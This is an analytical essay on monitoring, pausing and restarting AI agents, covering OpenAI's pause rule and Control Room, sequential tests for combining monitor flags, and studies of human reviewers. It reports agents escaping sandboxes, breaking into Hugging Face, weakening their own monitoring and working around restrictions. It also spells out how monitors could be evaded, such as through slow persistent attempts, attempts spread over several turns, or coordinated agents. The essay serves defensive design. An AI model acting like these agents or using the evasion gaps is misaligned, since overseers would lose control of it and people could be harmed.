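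Under the rule, a researcher who wants a training run to continue also has a reason to help establish the facts quickly, since doing nothing leads to a pause. An agent gains less by leaving a confusing record of its actions, because confusion no longer lets it keep running.

But OpenAI pages the research team, among others, and a pause delays that team's own work. The team might be tempted to call an unclear flag false just before the deadline. The word "conclusively" sets a high standard, but OpenAI doesn't specify who decides whether it has been met when the teams disagree. An operator copying the rule could require someone with no stake in the job to agree that the flag is false.

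The rule fails if nobody answers the page, because OpenAI has only stated what it expects people to do and the job doesn't pause automatically. Diario TI reported that in October the company was still building a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

Even then, the agent could continue for half an hour after the alert. The alternative is to pause first and investigate afterwards. In the invented example, this would stop all 30 real violations up to half an hour sooner. It would also interrupt all 100 jobs instead of 58, but the 42 extra pauses would each last less than half an hour. Pausing first is clearly better for jobs that can resume where they left off, which may be why OpenAI already does it for some critical alerts. It is harder to justify for jobs that lose hours of work when they halt.

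### Where the time goes

Stopping an agent after a violation takes three steps: the monitor detects the violation, a person or program decides what to do, and some mechanism carries out the decision. OpenAI has published figures for how long each step takes, but not for all three in a single incident.

| Source of the figure | Detection | Decision | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live incident, September 2026 | Flag within 15 minutes | Human review began 3 minutes later | |
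| Replay of the July incident | Alert about 30 minutes after the escape | | |
| August rule | | Up to 30 minutes | |
| Control Room, November 2026 | | | Up to 35 seconds |

In September, a model in training got onto the internet. That incident is the strongest evidence that the system can work on a live violation. The three minutes are the time until someone paid attention, not the time until someone stopped the agent. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

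The case also came from the only kind of workload for which a human can be paged at any hour. OpenAI's general figure is slower, with high-priority security alerts usually reaching the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert when paging is on.

If responders had used their full 30 minutes after the alert in the Hugging Face replay, and the stop had taken 35 seconds, the agents would have halted about an hour after leaving the sandbox. That is well before the break-in, which came more than 30 hours after the alert. According to a news agency report in The Tribune, OpenAI said it believed the warning would have given responders time to interrupt the agents.

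That belief rests on OpenAI's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent check of it. OpenAI strengthened the monitors after the incident, when it already knew what the agents had done, so the replay is an easier test than a new kind of escape would be. Recorded agents also can't react to being watched or interrupted.

Limited paging hours could use up the whole margin. The July incident began in an evaluation, and in October only alerts from training the most advanced models could page someone outside working hours. An evaluation alert raised at 6 p.m. on a Tuesday and not seen until 9 a.m. would wait 15 hours, or half the margin. An alert raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday would wait 63 hours until Monday morning, more than twice the margin. An automatic pause would remove this problem, so it would be far more valuable than a faster monitor.

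Detection can also take longer than the published cases suggest. For internal Codex traffic and the training of the most advanced models, the reviewer runs whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space, and at the end of each turn, when the agent hands control back. Turns can be long. If nothing triggers a review for three hours, an action at the start of that period goes unreviewed for three hours. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If checks ran exactly every 30 minutes, a violation at a random moment would wait 15 minutes on average and 30 at most, plus the time the review takes.

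These times apply only to violations that the monitor catches, and Diario TI reports that OpenAI's October post gives no detection rates. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two other GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this advantage came from tuning the monitor's instructions for Sol.

### Carrying out the stop

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for halting research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it stops model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

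1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor or a researcher has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses, and the job gets no more output.

An agent needs its model's output to choose its next action, so withholding that output halts the agent even if the rest of the job's software doesn't respond to the stop command. OpenAI put the stop in the inference engine because research code is scattered across many projects and changes often. A stop mechanism in each project would work only as long as every researcher maintained it. Requests reach the inference engine through fewer, more uniform routes, so OpenAI can check all of them there.

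Security is another reason to put the stop mechanism where agents can't reach it. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents have weakened their own monitoring during internal coding work. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Without that check, nobody could stop a job that had no ID.

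The 35-second delay comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions so that the system doesn't have to look them up for every request. A job can therefore keep using a permission briefly after Control Room withdraws it. An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions in that time, and a thousand such agents in one job could take 7,000. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. That would shorten the hour-long sequence above by only 1%, but it would matter more if a monitor ordered the stop by itself within seconds.

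Refusing model output doesn't stop everything the agent has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research process may continue without the model. For example, an ordinary script that the agent has already launched to copy files to another machine may finish without the model. Responders would have to stop the script separately or cut its network connection.

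Control Room is "fail-closed", meaning it refuses all requests if it breaks down. A fail-open system would let jobs continue, so an attacker could remove the restrictions by crashing it. The Insider reported that in November the fail-closed mode was already running for research on the most advanced models, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

However, this design lets a fault in one service halt research that has nothing wrong with it. If Control Room were unavailable for 0.1% of the year, jobs would lose almost nine hours. An attacker could also crash it to cause disruption. These risks are probably acceptable for research, because a delayed experiment can resume. The same design would be dangerous for an agent that controlled a hospital's ventilation, where sudden inaction could do harm.

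Even if the stop mechanism fails closed, the monitor may not. If a monitor crashes and sends no alerts, it looks the same as a working monitor with nothing to report, so nothing prompts Control Room to refuse the job. An operator could address this by making each permission depend on a recent signal that the monitor is working, so that the job stops if the signal does.

CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room, no count of the jobs it has stopped and no count of the stops caused by false alerts. The 35-second limit is therefore the company's own figure, and it does not measure whether the decisions to stop are good.

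### What a pause leaves in place

OpenAI runs a version of its monitoring on customers' use of its most capable models. Its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, states that stopping a conversation "does not undo earlier actions". If an agent has deleted six of ten folders when it is stopped, those six stay deleted.

What happens after a flag depends on how the customer's software communicates with the model. The Responses API and Chat Completions are two interfaces for sending requests to OpenAI's models.

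| Type of request | Monitored? | Response to a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that links successive requests | Yes | OpenAI can block the rest of the conversation |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Yes | An alert, if the customer has set one up |
| Chat Completions | No | None from this system, though other safety checks apply |

The system can recognise that a new request continues a conversation it flagged if the requests are linked, for example by OpenAI's own method of condensing long conversations or by a connection that stays open between requests. Without such a link, the next request looks like the start of a new conversation, so the system does not hold it back.

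This means that identical behaviour can lead to a stop, an alert or nothing at all. The difference comes from a technical choice that a programmer may have made long before anyone thought about monitoring, not from severity or confidence. A customer who wants automatic stops has to choose the right kind of request, because setting up alerts doesn't turn on automatic stopping.

The alert includes a field called `request_paused`. A value of "true" means that OpenAI registered a block, but doesn't confirm that the agent stopped, so OpenAI tells customers to check their own task and tool records. After a block, the customer's software should send no further actions for that conversation and shouldn't retry automatically. It should also preserve the records so that the person responsible can compare what the agent did with what she had asked for.

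She may have to do this with little information. The alert gives at most a general category of concern, and may omit even that for customers whose agreements prevent OpenAI from retaining their data. An engineer told only that her agent may have mishandled sensitive data would need to search the agent's tool calls to find out which data. She may never find out if her software didn't record those calls.

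Inside OpenAI, a severe flag can go to a security team. For outside use, NDTV Profit reported that the system doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where technically possible, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can send alerts to their own security staff.

This protects customers' privacy, and it often puts the decision with the person who knows most about it. For example, only the user can say whether "clean up old branches" included the shared server. But a small company may have no security staff, and an alert at night may sit unread until morning. The customer also sees only its own cases. If agents at 50 companies misbehaved in the same unusual way, each might dismiss its case as a glitch, while an internal alignment team that compares reports would notice the pattern.

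OpenAI advises customers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. That is sound advice for anyone using an asynchronous monitor. An agent that can make bank transfers needs a check before each large transfer, because a flag raised ten minutes later won't reverse it.

### Who may restart the work?

The developer guide says that there is no general way to resume a conversation that the monitoring has stopped, so an automatic "pause" can end the conversation for a customer. She can start a new one, but the agent won't have the earlier context, including how any half-finished work got there, unless she supplies it. A false alarm is then much more disruptive than a delay of a few minutes to dismiss the flag.

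At OpenAI, the decision to restart work has depended mostly on the environment it runs in. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused all research runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. On 18 August, a significant number were still on hold, and OpenAI was giving priority to safety and alignment research.

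Reviewing each workload is slow, but restarting them all at once would have been hard to defend. Although most of the agents in the paused jobs had probably done nothing wrong, the jobs shared an environment that agents had shown they could escape, so clearing individual agents of suspicion wouldn't have made it safe to continue.

The August rule specifies which teams should pause a job but not who may lift the pause. OpenAI's later documents deal mainly with larger decisions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run of a frontier model. The company says it is still building towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation. Control Room now requires an approved safety case for every research job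 in which a model acts as an agent.

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves a lot of discretion. For a single paused job, an operator could use a simpler rule that lets the job's owner lift the pause after a minor flag but requires the agreement of someone outside the project after a severe one.

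Whoever restarts the job also has to consider what changed during the pause. Suppose an agent lists twelve old branches at 10 a.m. and issues a command to delete every branch whose name matches a pattern. The system pauses the agent, and a reviewer who has seen the list approves the command at 2 p.m. Meanwhile, a colleague has created three new branches with matching names, so the approved command now deletes fifteen branches instead of twelve.

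The system can prevent this by attaching the approval to the twelve named branches and checking, just before the deletion, that none of them has changed. If any branch has changed, the reviewer should see the case again. An approval could also expire after an hour, although a busy project can change in minutes.

Half-finished work is more troublesome. If an agent is paused after copying 60% of a database to a new server, customers may keep placing orders on the old one. When the agent resumes, its notes show the first 60% as complete, but some of those records are now out of date. Passwords and access permissions may also expire during a long pause, and an agent that is locked out could look for another way in and raise a more serious flag. The system should therefore tell the agent how long the pause lasted and have it recheck the current state before allowing any destructive action.

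Sometimes the operator changes the environment on purpose. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, The Insider reported. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company used its strongest models to attack the new offline environments, and that they found new paths to the internet. A rebuilt sandbox can have weaknesses the old one lacked, so it needs its own tests before the job restarts. The monitor also needs retesting, because a task that once relied on the internet may now fail, and an agent's harmless attempts to get around the failure could look a lot like an escape.

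## When should several weak warnings count as one strong one?

A monitor that evaluates each action separately can approve every step of a session that causes harm. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a working file to test a fix. An hour later it compresses its working files to save space, and that evening it attaches the compressed file to a public bug report. Coding agents routinely copy, compress and attach files. Together, these steps make the customer records public, but a monitor that checks only the last step has little reason to block the attachment.

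OpenAI ran into this problem with a model built to work alone for very long periods, the same model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that during limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually, although nobody would have approved the whole sequence. OpenAI paused internal use of the model.

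### A monitor for the whole session

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better in long sessions, and made it easier for users to inspect what the agent had done. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm is false.

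OpenAI then replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. They caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. It gives three examples:

- The agent started a second coding session with a setting that removes safety checks, which it didn't need for the task.
- While looking for a missing resource, it explored other machines belonging to its user and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some belonging to other employees.
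- It issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

The last two seem to have been minor partly by luck. A judge who went by the expected harm might have rated them higher.

OpenAI gives no counts, recall or false-positive rate for the replay. It acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat the misaligned action, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environments are imperfect. As with the Hugging Face replay, OpenAI had also designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind. The company restored limited access, kept tuning the monitor to interrupt less, and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks. This is mildly reassuring, but the report would not include any circumvention that OpenAI failed to notice.

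Researchers have built other monitors that read sequences. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes ChainWatch, which matches an agent's tool calls to the six stages of a typical attack, so the order of the calls counts as evidence. *TrajAD* (2026) also tries to find the step where a session went wrong, so that the agent can return to that step and retry instead of restarting the whole task.

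A monitor that rereads the whole session after each of 500 steps processes about 250 times as much text as one that reads each step once, although reusing earlier processing reduces the computation required.

### Adding up flags

An operator who already has a step-by-step monitor can get some of the benefit by adding up its flags. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* for deciding between two hypotheses as observations arrive.

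Suppose the monitor flags 2% of steps in a benign session and 20% in a bad one. Each step changes the session's score by the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\text{flag: } \ln\frac{0.20}{0.02} = 2.30, \qquad \text{no flag: } \ln\frac{0.80}{0.98} = -0.20.$$

The operator chooses a false-alarm target $\alpha$ and a miss target $\beta$, and these determine two limits. For $\alpha$ = 0.1% and $\beta$ = 10%, they are

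$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = 6.80 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha} = -2.30.$$

The test classifies the session as bad if the score reaches the upper limit and as benign if it reaches the lower limit. Otherwise the monitor keeps watching. Three flags in a row bring the score to 6.91, which is enough to reach the upper limit. With one clean step among them, the score is 6.70 and the test continues. Four flags are enough if no more than 11 clean steps separate them. A bad session typically reaches a decision after about 20 steps.

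These limits control the error rates, but the probability that a flagged session is bad also depends on the base rate. The table assumes that one session in 1,000 is bad and that the flags come at the start of the session. The last column uses the invented figures from the earlier example, in which a pause is better than a second look when confidence is above 9/H.

| Flags in a row | Probability that the session is bad | Harm (H) above which a pause beats a second look |
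|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 910 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 99 |
| 3 | 50% | 18 |
| 4 | 91% | 10 |

Justifying a pause therefore takes one flag when H is 1,000, two when H is 100 and four when H is just above 10. If bad sessions are ten times rarer, each case needs roughly one more flag. An operator who requires the same number of flags for every kind of suspicion will pause too late for severe ones and too readily for minor ones.

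Adding up flags only works if the monitor flags individual steps. In the customer records example, the step-by-step monitor might flag nothing, so the total would stay low. Only a monitor that reads the steps together could catch that case.

### A long clean record

Wald's test can finish with a verdict of "benign", and 12 clean steps at the start would be enough to reach that verdict and end the monitoring. That makes sense for a batch of factory goods, whose quality doesn't change during the inspection, but an agent may go wrong in its fifth hour. The software in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) keeps a reliability certificate in force after issuing it, even when later evidence contradicts it. The researchers confirmed this by putting a certified process through 340 consecutive failures.

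Without the lower limit, the score would fall to around −76 after 500 ordinary steps, and the agent could then trigger about 35 flags in a row without reaching the upper limit.

In *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004) faced the same difficulty with computers that behave normally until a worm infects them. They reset the score to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long clean record does not offset later flags, and three flags in a row are enough at any point in the session.

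However, the 0.1% false-alarm target no longer covers the whole session, because the test keeps restarting. With the rates in the example and independent flags, a benign agent would trigger a false alarm about once in 15,000 steps, or about a 3% chance in a 500-step session. To bring that chance back to 0.1%, the operator would have to raise the limit to a little over 10, so that crossing it took five flags in a row.

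*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), a paper on control systems, uses a running product of evidence whose false-alarm bound holds however long the system runs. But this product can become very small during normal operation, which delays detection just as a very negative score does. For long agent sessions, resetting at zero with a higher limit seems better, because the danger may come late.

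The operator also has to guess how often a bad session draws flags. If the assumed rate is 20%, the score rises over time only if the monitor flags more than about 8% of steps. An agent that draws flags on 5% of steps, two and a half times the benign rate, would usually go undetected. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that current monitoring is especially likely to miss such slow, persistent attempts.

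*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) averages the evidence over many possible rates, from just above the benign rate to almost 100%, instead of relying on a single guess. This helps with slow cases, but even a test designed specifically to distinguish 5% from 2% would need roughly 400 steps.

### Counting refusals

Coding agents in 2026 use simpler rules. Anthropic's auto mode escalates to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar limit for Codex, where a separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Users can easily understand these counters, which don't require anyone to estimate how a bad session behaves.

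A fixed total of blocks is a poor measure of suspicion because it ignores the session's length. As calculated earlier, an honest agent in auto mode reaches 20 blocks from false blocks alone after about 5,000 checked actions. An agent that is blocked 20 times in its first 100 actions is far more worrying, but it triggers the same response.

Counting only the last 50 reviews fixes this. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of requests and its errors are independent, ten refusals in 50 will almost never happen by chance. But an agent that is refused on every sixth request never has more than nine refusals in any 50 reviews, and never three in a row, so it can continue indefinitely. The sequential test in the example would cross its limit at the fifth or sixth refusal.

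Network security research offers some evidence on how the two methods compare. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004), Jung, Paxson and colleagues used Wald's test to detect outside computers that probe a network for vulnerable machines. These scanners often fail to connect because they don't know which addresses are in use. The researchers assumed that 20% of a benign computer's first connections fail, compared with 80% of a scanner's.

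One laboratory's existing system flagged an outside computer as a scanner once it had tried 20 addresses, and it had flagged 122. The sequential test identified all 122 after an average of four attempts. It also flagged 33 of 2,811 computers that the researchers had classified as benign, a rate of 1.2% against a target of 1%. Most of the 33 were web crawlers and proxies. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that part of their evaluation is nearly circular, because they used the share of failed connections to separate likely scanners from benign computers. The result for the 122 scanners is more convincing because the older system had identified them.

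### When one mistake produces several flags

The figures so far mostly depend on flags being independent, but a monitor that wrongly blocks an action will probably block a retry for the same reason. With a 0.4% false-positive rate and independent errors, a run of three false blocks would start about once in 16 million actions. If the agent retries each blocked action and the monitor wrongly blocks 60% of the retries (an invented figure), such a run would start about once in 700 actions.

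Wald's test has the same weakness, because three flags from one misunderstanding cross the limit. Jung and colleagues note that when outcomes depend on each other, the test should use their joint probability, which is harder to calculate. Suppose the monitor flags 60% of retries in benign sessions and 80% in bad ones. Each repeated flag then adds only ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 to the score instead of 2.30, so three flags in a row bring it to 2.88, far below the limit.

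An accurate average flag rate is not enough either, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* makes the same point about the success rates of agent systems. In an extreme case, a monitor might flag every step in 2% of benign sessions, perhaps because they use an unfamiliar tool, and no steps in the others. The average is still 2%, but the test would wrongly flag 2% of benign sessions, 20 times the target. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, its false-alarm guarantee requires the probability of each event, given everything before it, to stay at or below the assumed rate, but doesn't require the events to be independent. Retries of a wrongly blocked action would violate that condition.

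The simplest remedy is to count repeats of the same action once. Jung and colleagues did this by ignoring further attempts to connect to the same address. An operator can also exclude refusals that have a known innocent cause. In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2011), Alsaleh and van Oorschot found that 19% to 50% of the computers flagged by Jung and colleagues' test were false positives. Many had tried to reach a service that was temporarily switched off. Ignoring failed connections to services that had recently been available removed 29% of the false positives in one dataset and 77% in the other. An agent might be refused for similar reasons, such as an expired password or a server that is down for maintenance.

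### Is a second attempt suspicious?

The Medicare case led Arora to think that a monitor should flag an agent that "was denied access, then tried a different way again". The agent's task was to summarise publicly available data on medical spending, so being denied access should have suggested that it was looking in the wrong place.

The difficulty is that developers tell blocked agents to look for another way. Anthropic instructs a blocked agent to find a safer path, and OpenAI tells Codex to continue only with a "materially safer alternative" or ask the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals.

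That figure limits how much a second attempt can count as evidence of misbehavior. If honest agents try another way after at least half of refusals, a second attempt can at most double the odds that the session is bad, even if every misbehaving agent makes one. That would add at most 0.69 to the score, less than a third of what an ordinary flag adds. Refusals are also common in honest work. The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues tested refused 0.9% of requests that users had approved. If those refusals were independent, an agent making 100 such requests would have about a 60% chance of at least one refusal.

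A monitor can learn more from what the second attempt would achieve. Both companies forbid working around a refusal, so an agent that tries another route to the same forbidden outcome deserves much more suspicion than one that changes its plan. Suppose, again with invented figures, that honest agents attempt a workaround after 2% of refusals and misbehaving ones after 60%. A workaround would then add 3.4 to the score, more than an ordinary flag. In the Medicare case, switching to a published dataset would have been a change of plan, while trying another way into the same restricted system was a workaround.

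The monitor should also keep the reason for each refusal in its history, because the reason affects how it should judge a retry. Suppose auto mode refuses a deletion because it is unclear which folder the agent means. If the agent tries again with the folder's name written out, it is still pursuing the same outcome, but it has removed the objection. The same retry would be a violation if the user had forbidden the deletion.

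### Whose history counts?

Codex counts refusals within one turn and restarts the count when the next turn begins, so attempts spread over several turns may never reach the limit. An operator could instead keep one score for the whole task, including the work of any subagents. If the user examines a pause and finds it was a false alarm, the monitor should remove the flags she has cleared. Otherwise the score stays near the limit, and the next false flag pauses the session again.

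Even a complete history of one agent can fail to reveal coordinated behaviour. Roughly 700 agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and Arora told The Indian Express, "Individually, none looked suspicious". Alsaleh and van Oorschot describe the same weakness in network monitoring, where an attacker can divide the addresses among many computers so that each stays below the threshold. To address this, an operator could also add up flags by target. A single refused connection to an outside server means little, but 50 agents trying to reach the same server within an hour would justify an investigation, even if each tried only once.

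## Do human reviewers catch what the monitor sends them?

Auto mode, OpenAI's internal monitors and many other systems refer an action to a person when software can't decide whether to allow it. This helps only if that person stops the harmful actions and lets the legitimate ones through. Most of the evidence concerns a slightly different task, in which a developer approves an agent's commands one by one, without a monitor first picking out the suspicious ones.

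### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

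The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

(The 137, the 110 and the totals of 910 and 116 follow from the published counts by subtraction.)

A person backing up auto mode would see only the 116 commands it allowed. Testers refused 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, so the commands that got past the classifier were harder for people to catch too. Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

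The share of testers who refused a dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Testers who approve quickly get through more prompts, so part of the decline may reflect which testers got that far rather than fatigue.

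The 13.6% may understate how careful developers are with their own systems. The testers worked in a test environment with no data or colleagues to protect, and some may have assumed that a destructive command there would do no harm. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. With only one command per person, the study also can't show whether everyone catches a dangerous command about one time in seven or a careful seventh of people catch nearly all of them. In the second case, an operator could do much better by choosing careful reviewers.

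Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands. It also doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the testers and auto mode refused, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

### What users approve in their own work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. They could still be reviewing carefully. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer who refused every harmful command and nothing else would approve 99.9%. We can't tell from the approval rate whether users are refusing the prompts they should.

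Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they clearly read them. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, so the figure doesn't show that she would notice a danger in one. The way products present commands may explain part of the difference. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most approval prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line. This gives a reviewer far less to judge than a plan or a preview of file changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and identified uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31 of them. Even a short command such as `python3 setup.py` can hide a problem, because approving it permits whatever the script contains.

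Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

The company also compared the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use, and had a model grade each one on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The other measured the severity of the harm, with these anchors:

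- 0: a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file
- 7: production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a production database
- 10: irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code

Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

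These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session in either mode. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 in each. Then 63 of the flagged sessions with manual approval would be seriously harmful, compared with 24 in auto mode. But if the pipeline flagged 3,000 of the auto mode sessions, perhaps because they run for longer, 72 of them would be seriously harmful, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode.

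Users also choose the mode themselves, and someone about to change a live database may turn on manual approval because the work is dangerous. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. The comparison covers real work, but the experiment is stronger evidence that auto mode itself prevents harm.

### When a monitor chooses the cases

Approving every command is a different job from examining a few suspicious ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested both with 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Every request described the action in plain language.

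One group decided on all 18 actions and refused 59.6% of the overreach. For a second group, a model let eight legitimate actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. This group refused 53.9% of the overreach, even though it made up most of their list. The small difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the shorter list made people more accurate.

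Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers, but their task was easier in some ways. More than a third of the actions were overreach, the whole study took about 11 minutes, and nobody had to interpret a shell command. However, some of the approvals were probably deliberate, because overreach is sometimes welcome. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport unasked, while only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

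A third group could set standing rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the rules sent back to them. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so an operator can't rely on reviewers to say whether their reviews are working. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supports this with a preliminary study of 12 people, who could describe lapses in their oversight but didn't necessarily recognise them as they happened.

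Whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on how many real violations the reviewer catches. The invented example for the expected-loss rule assumed that a pause with human review leaves 10% of the harm. If the reviewer catches only 54% of real violations, the pause leaves 46%, and the confidence needed to justify a pause over a second look in the background rises from 9/H to about 32/H. At H = 1,000, that is a rise from 0.9% to 3.2%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the pause leaves more harm than the second look does, so it is never the better choice.

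### Checking the result instead of the action

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand and often drafted a plan with the agent, but they rarely watched it work. Most of the discussion was about reviewing the finished code, partly because the developers gave agents small tasks that were over quickly. When they caught an agent going wrong midway, some found it easier to stop it and start again than to correct it.

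The developers also found the code hard to review, because there was a lot of it and they hadn't written it. So they took shortcuts, such as assuming the agent had followed its plan, treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimming the agent's summary. When they didn't know a programming library, they tended to trust the agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations to the volume of work. The shortcuts may be good enough for faulty code, because a developer can fix a bug before anyone uses the program. They are much less suitable for unauthorised actions, because all the tests can pass even after an agent has deleted a colleague's branch or copied a password to another server.

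The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. More recent surveys suggest that live supervision has become more common, or at least that more people claim to do it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 69% of the 107 software practitioners who answered the survey's questions about permissions reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping agents when necessary. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, but a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee described approving everything when a delivery was due in three hours.

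Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without looking closely. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people review better when they can see a command's effect as well as the command itself.

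### What a reviewer needs

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for the cloud provider's customers, recommends giving reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the relevant data sources and the possible consequences. A reviewer also needs to know which instruction the action may exceed, what she can do about it and how long she has. For the branch deletion, a request could look like this:

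| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| The act and its effect | Delete 12 branches on the shared server. Three belong to other people, and the server keeps no copies. |
| The instruction it may exceed | "Clean up old branches" |
| The evidence | The user never mentioned the server. The three colleagues' branches changed last week. |
| The options | Approve these 12, delete only the local copies, refuse this command, or forbid all deletions on the server |
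| The time left | The command is on hold until 5 p.m. If nobody answers, the branches stay. |
| The authority to stop | The reviewer may pause or end the session without asking the project's owner. |

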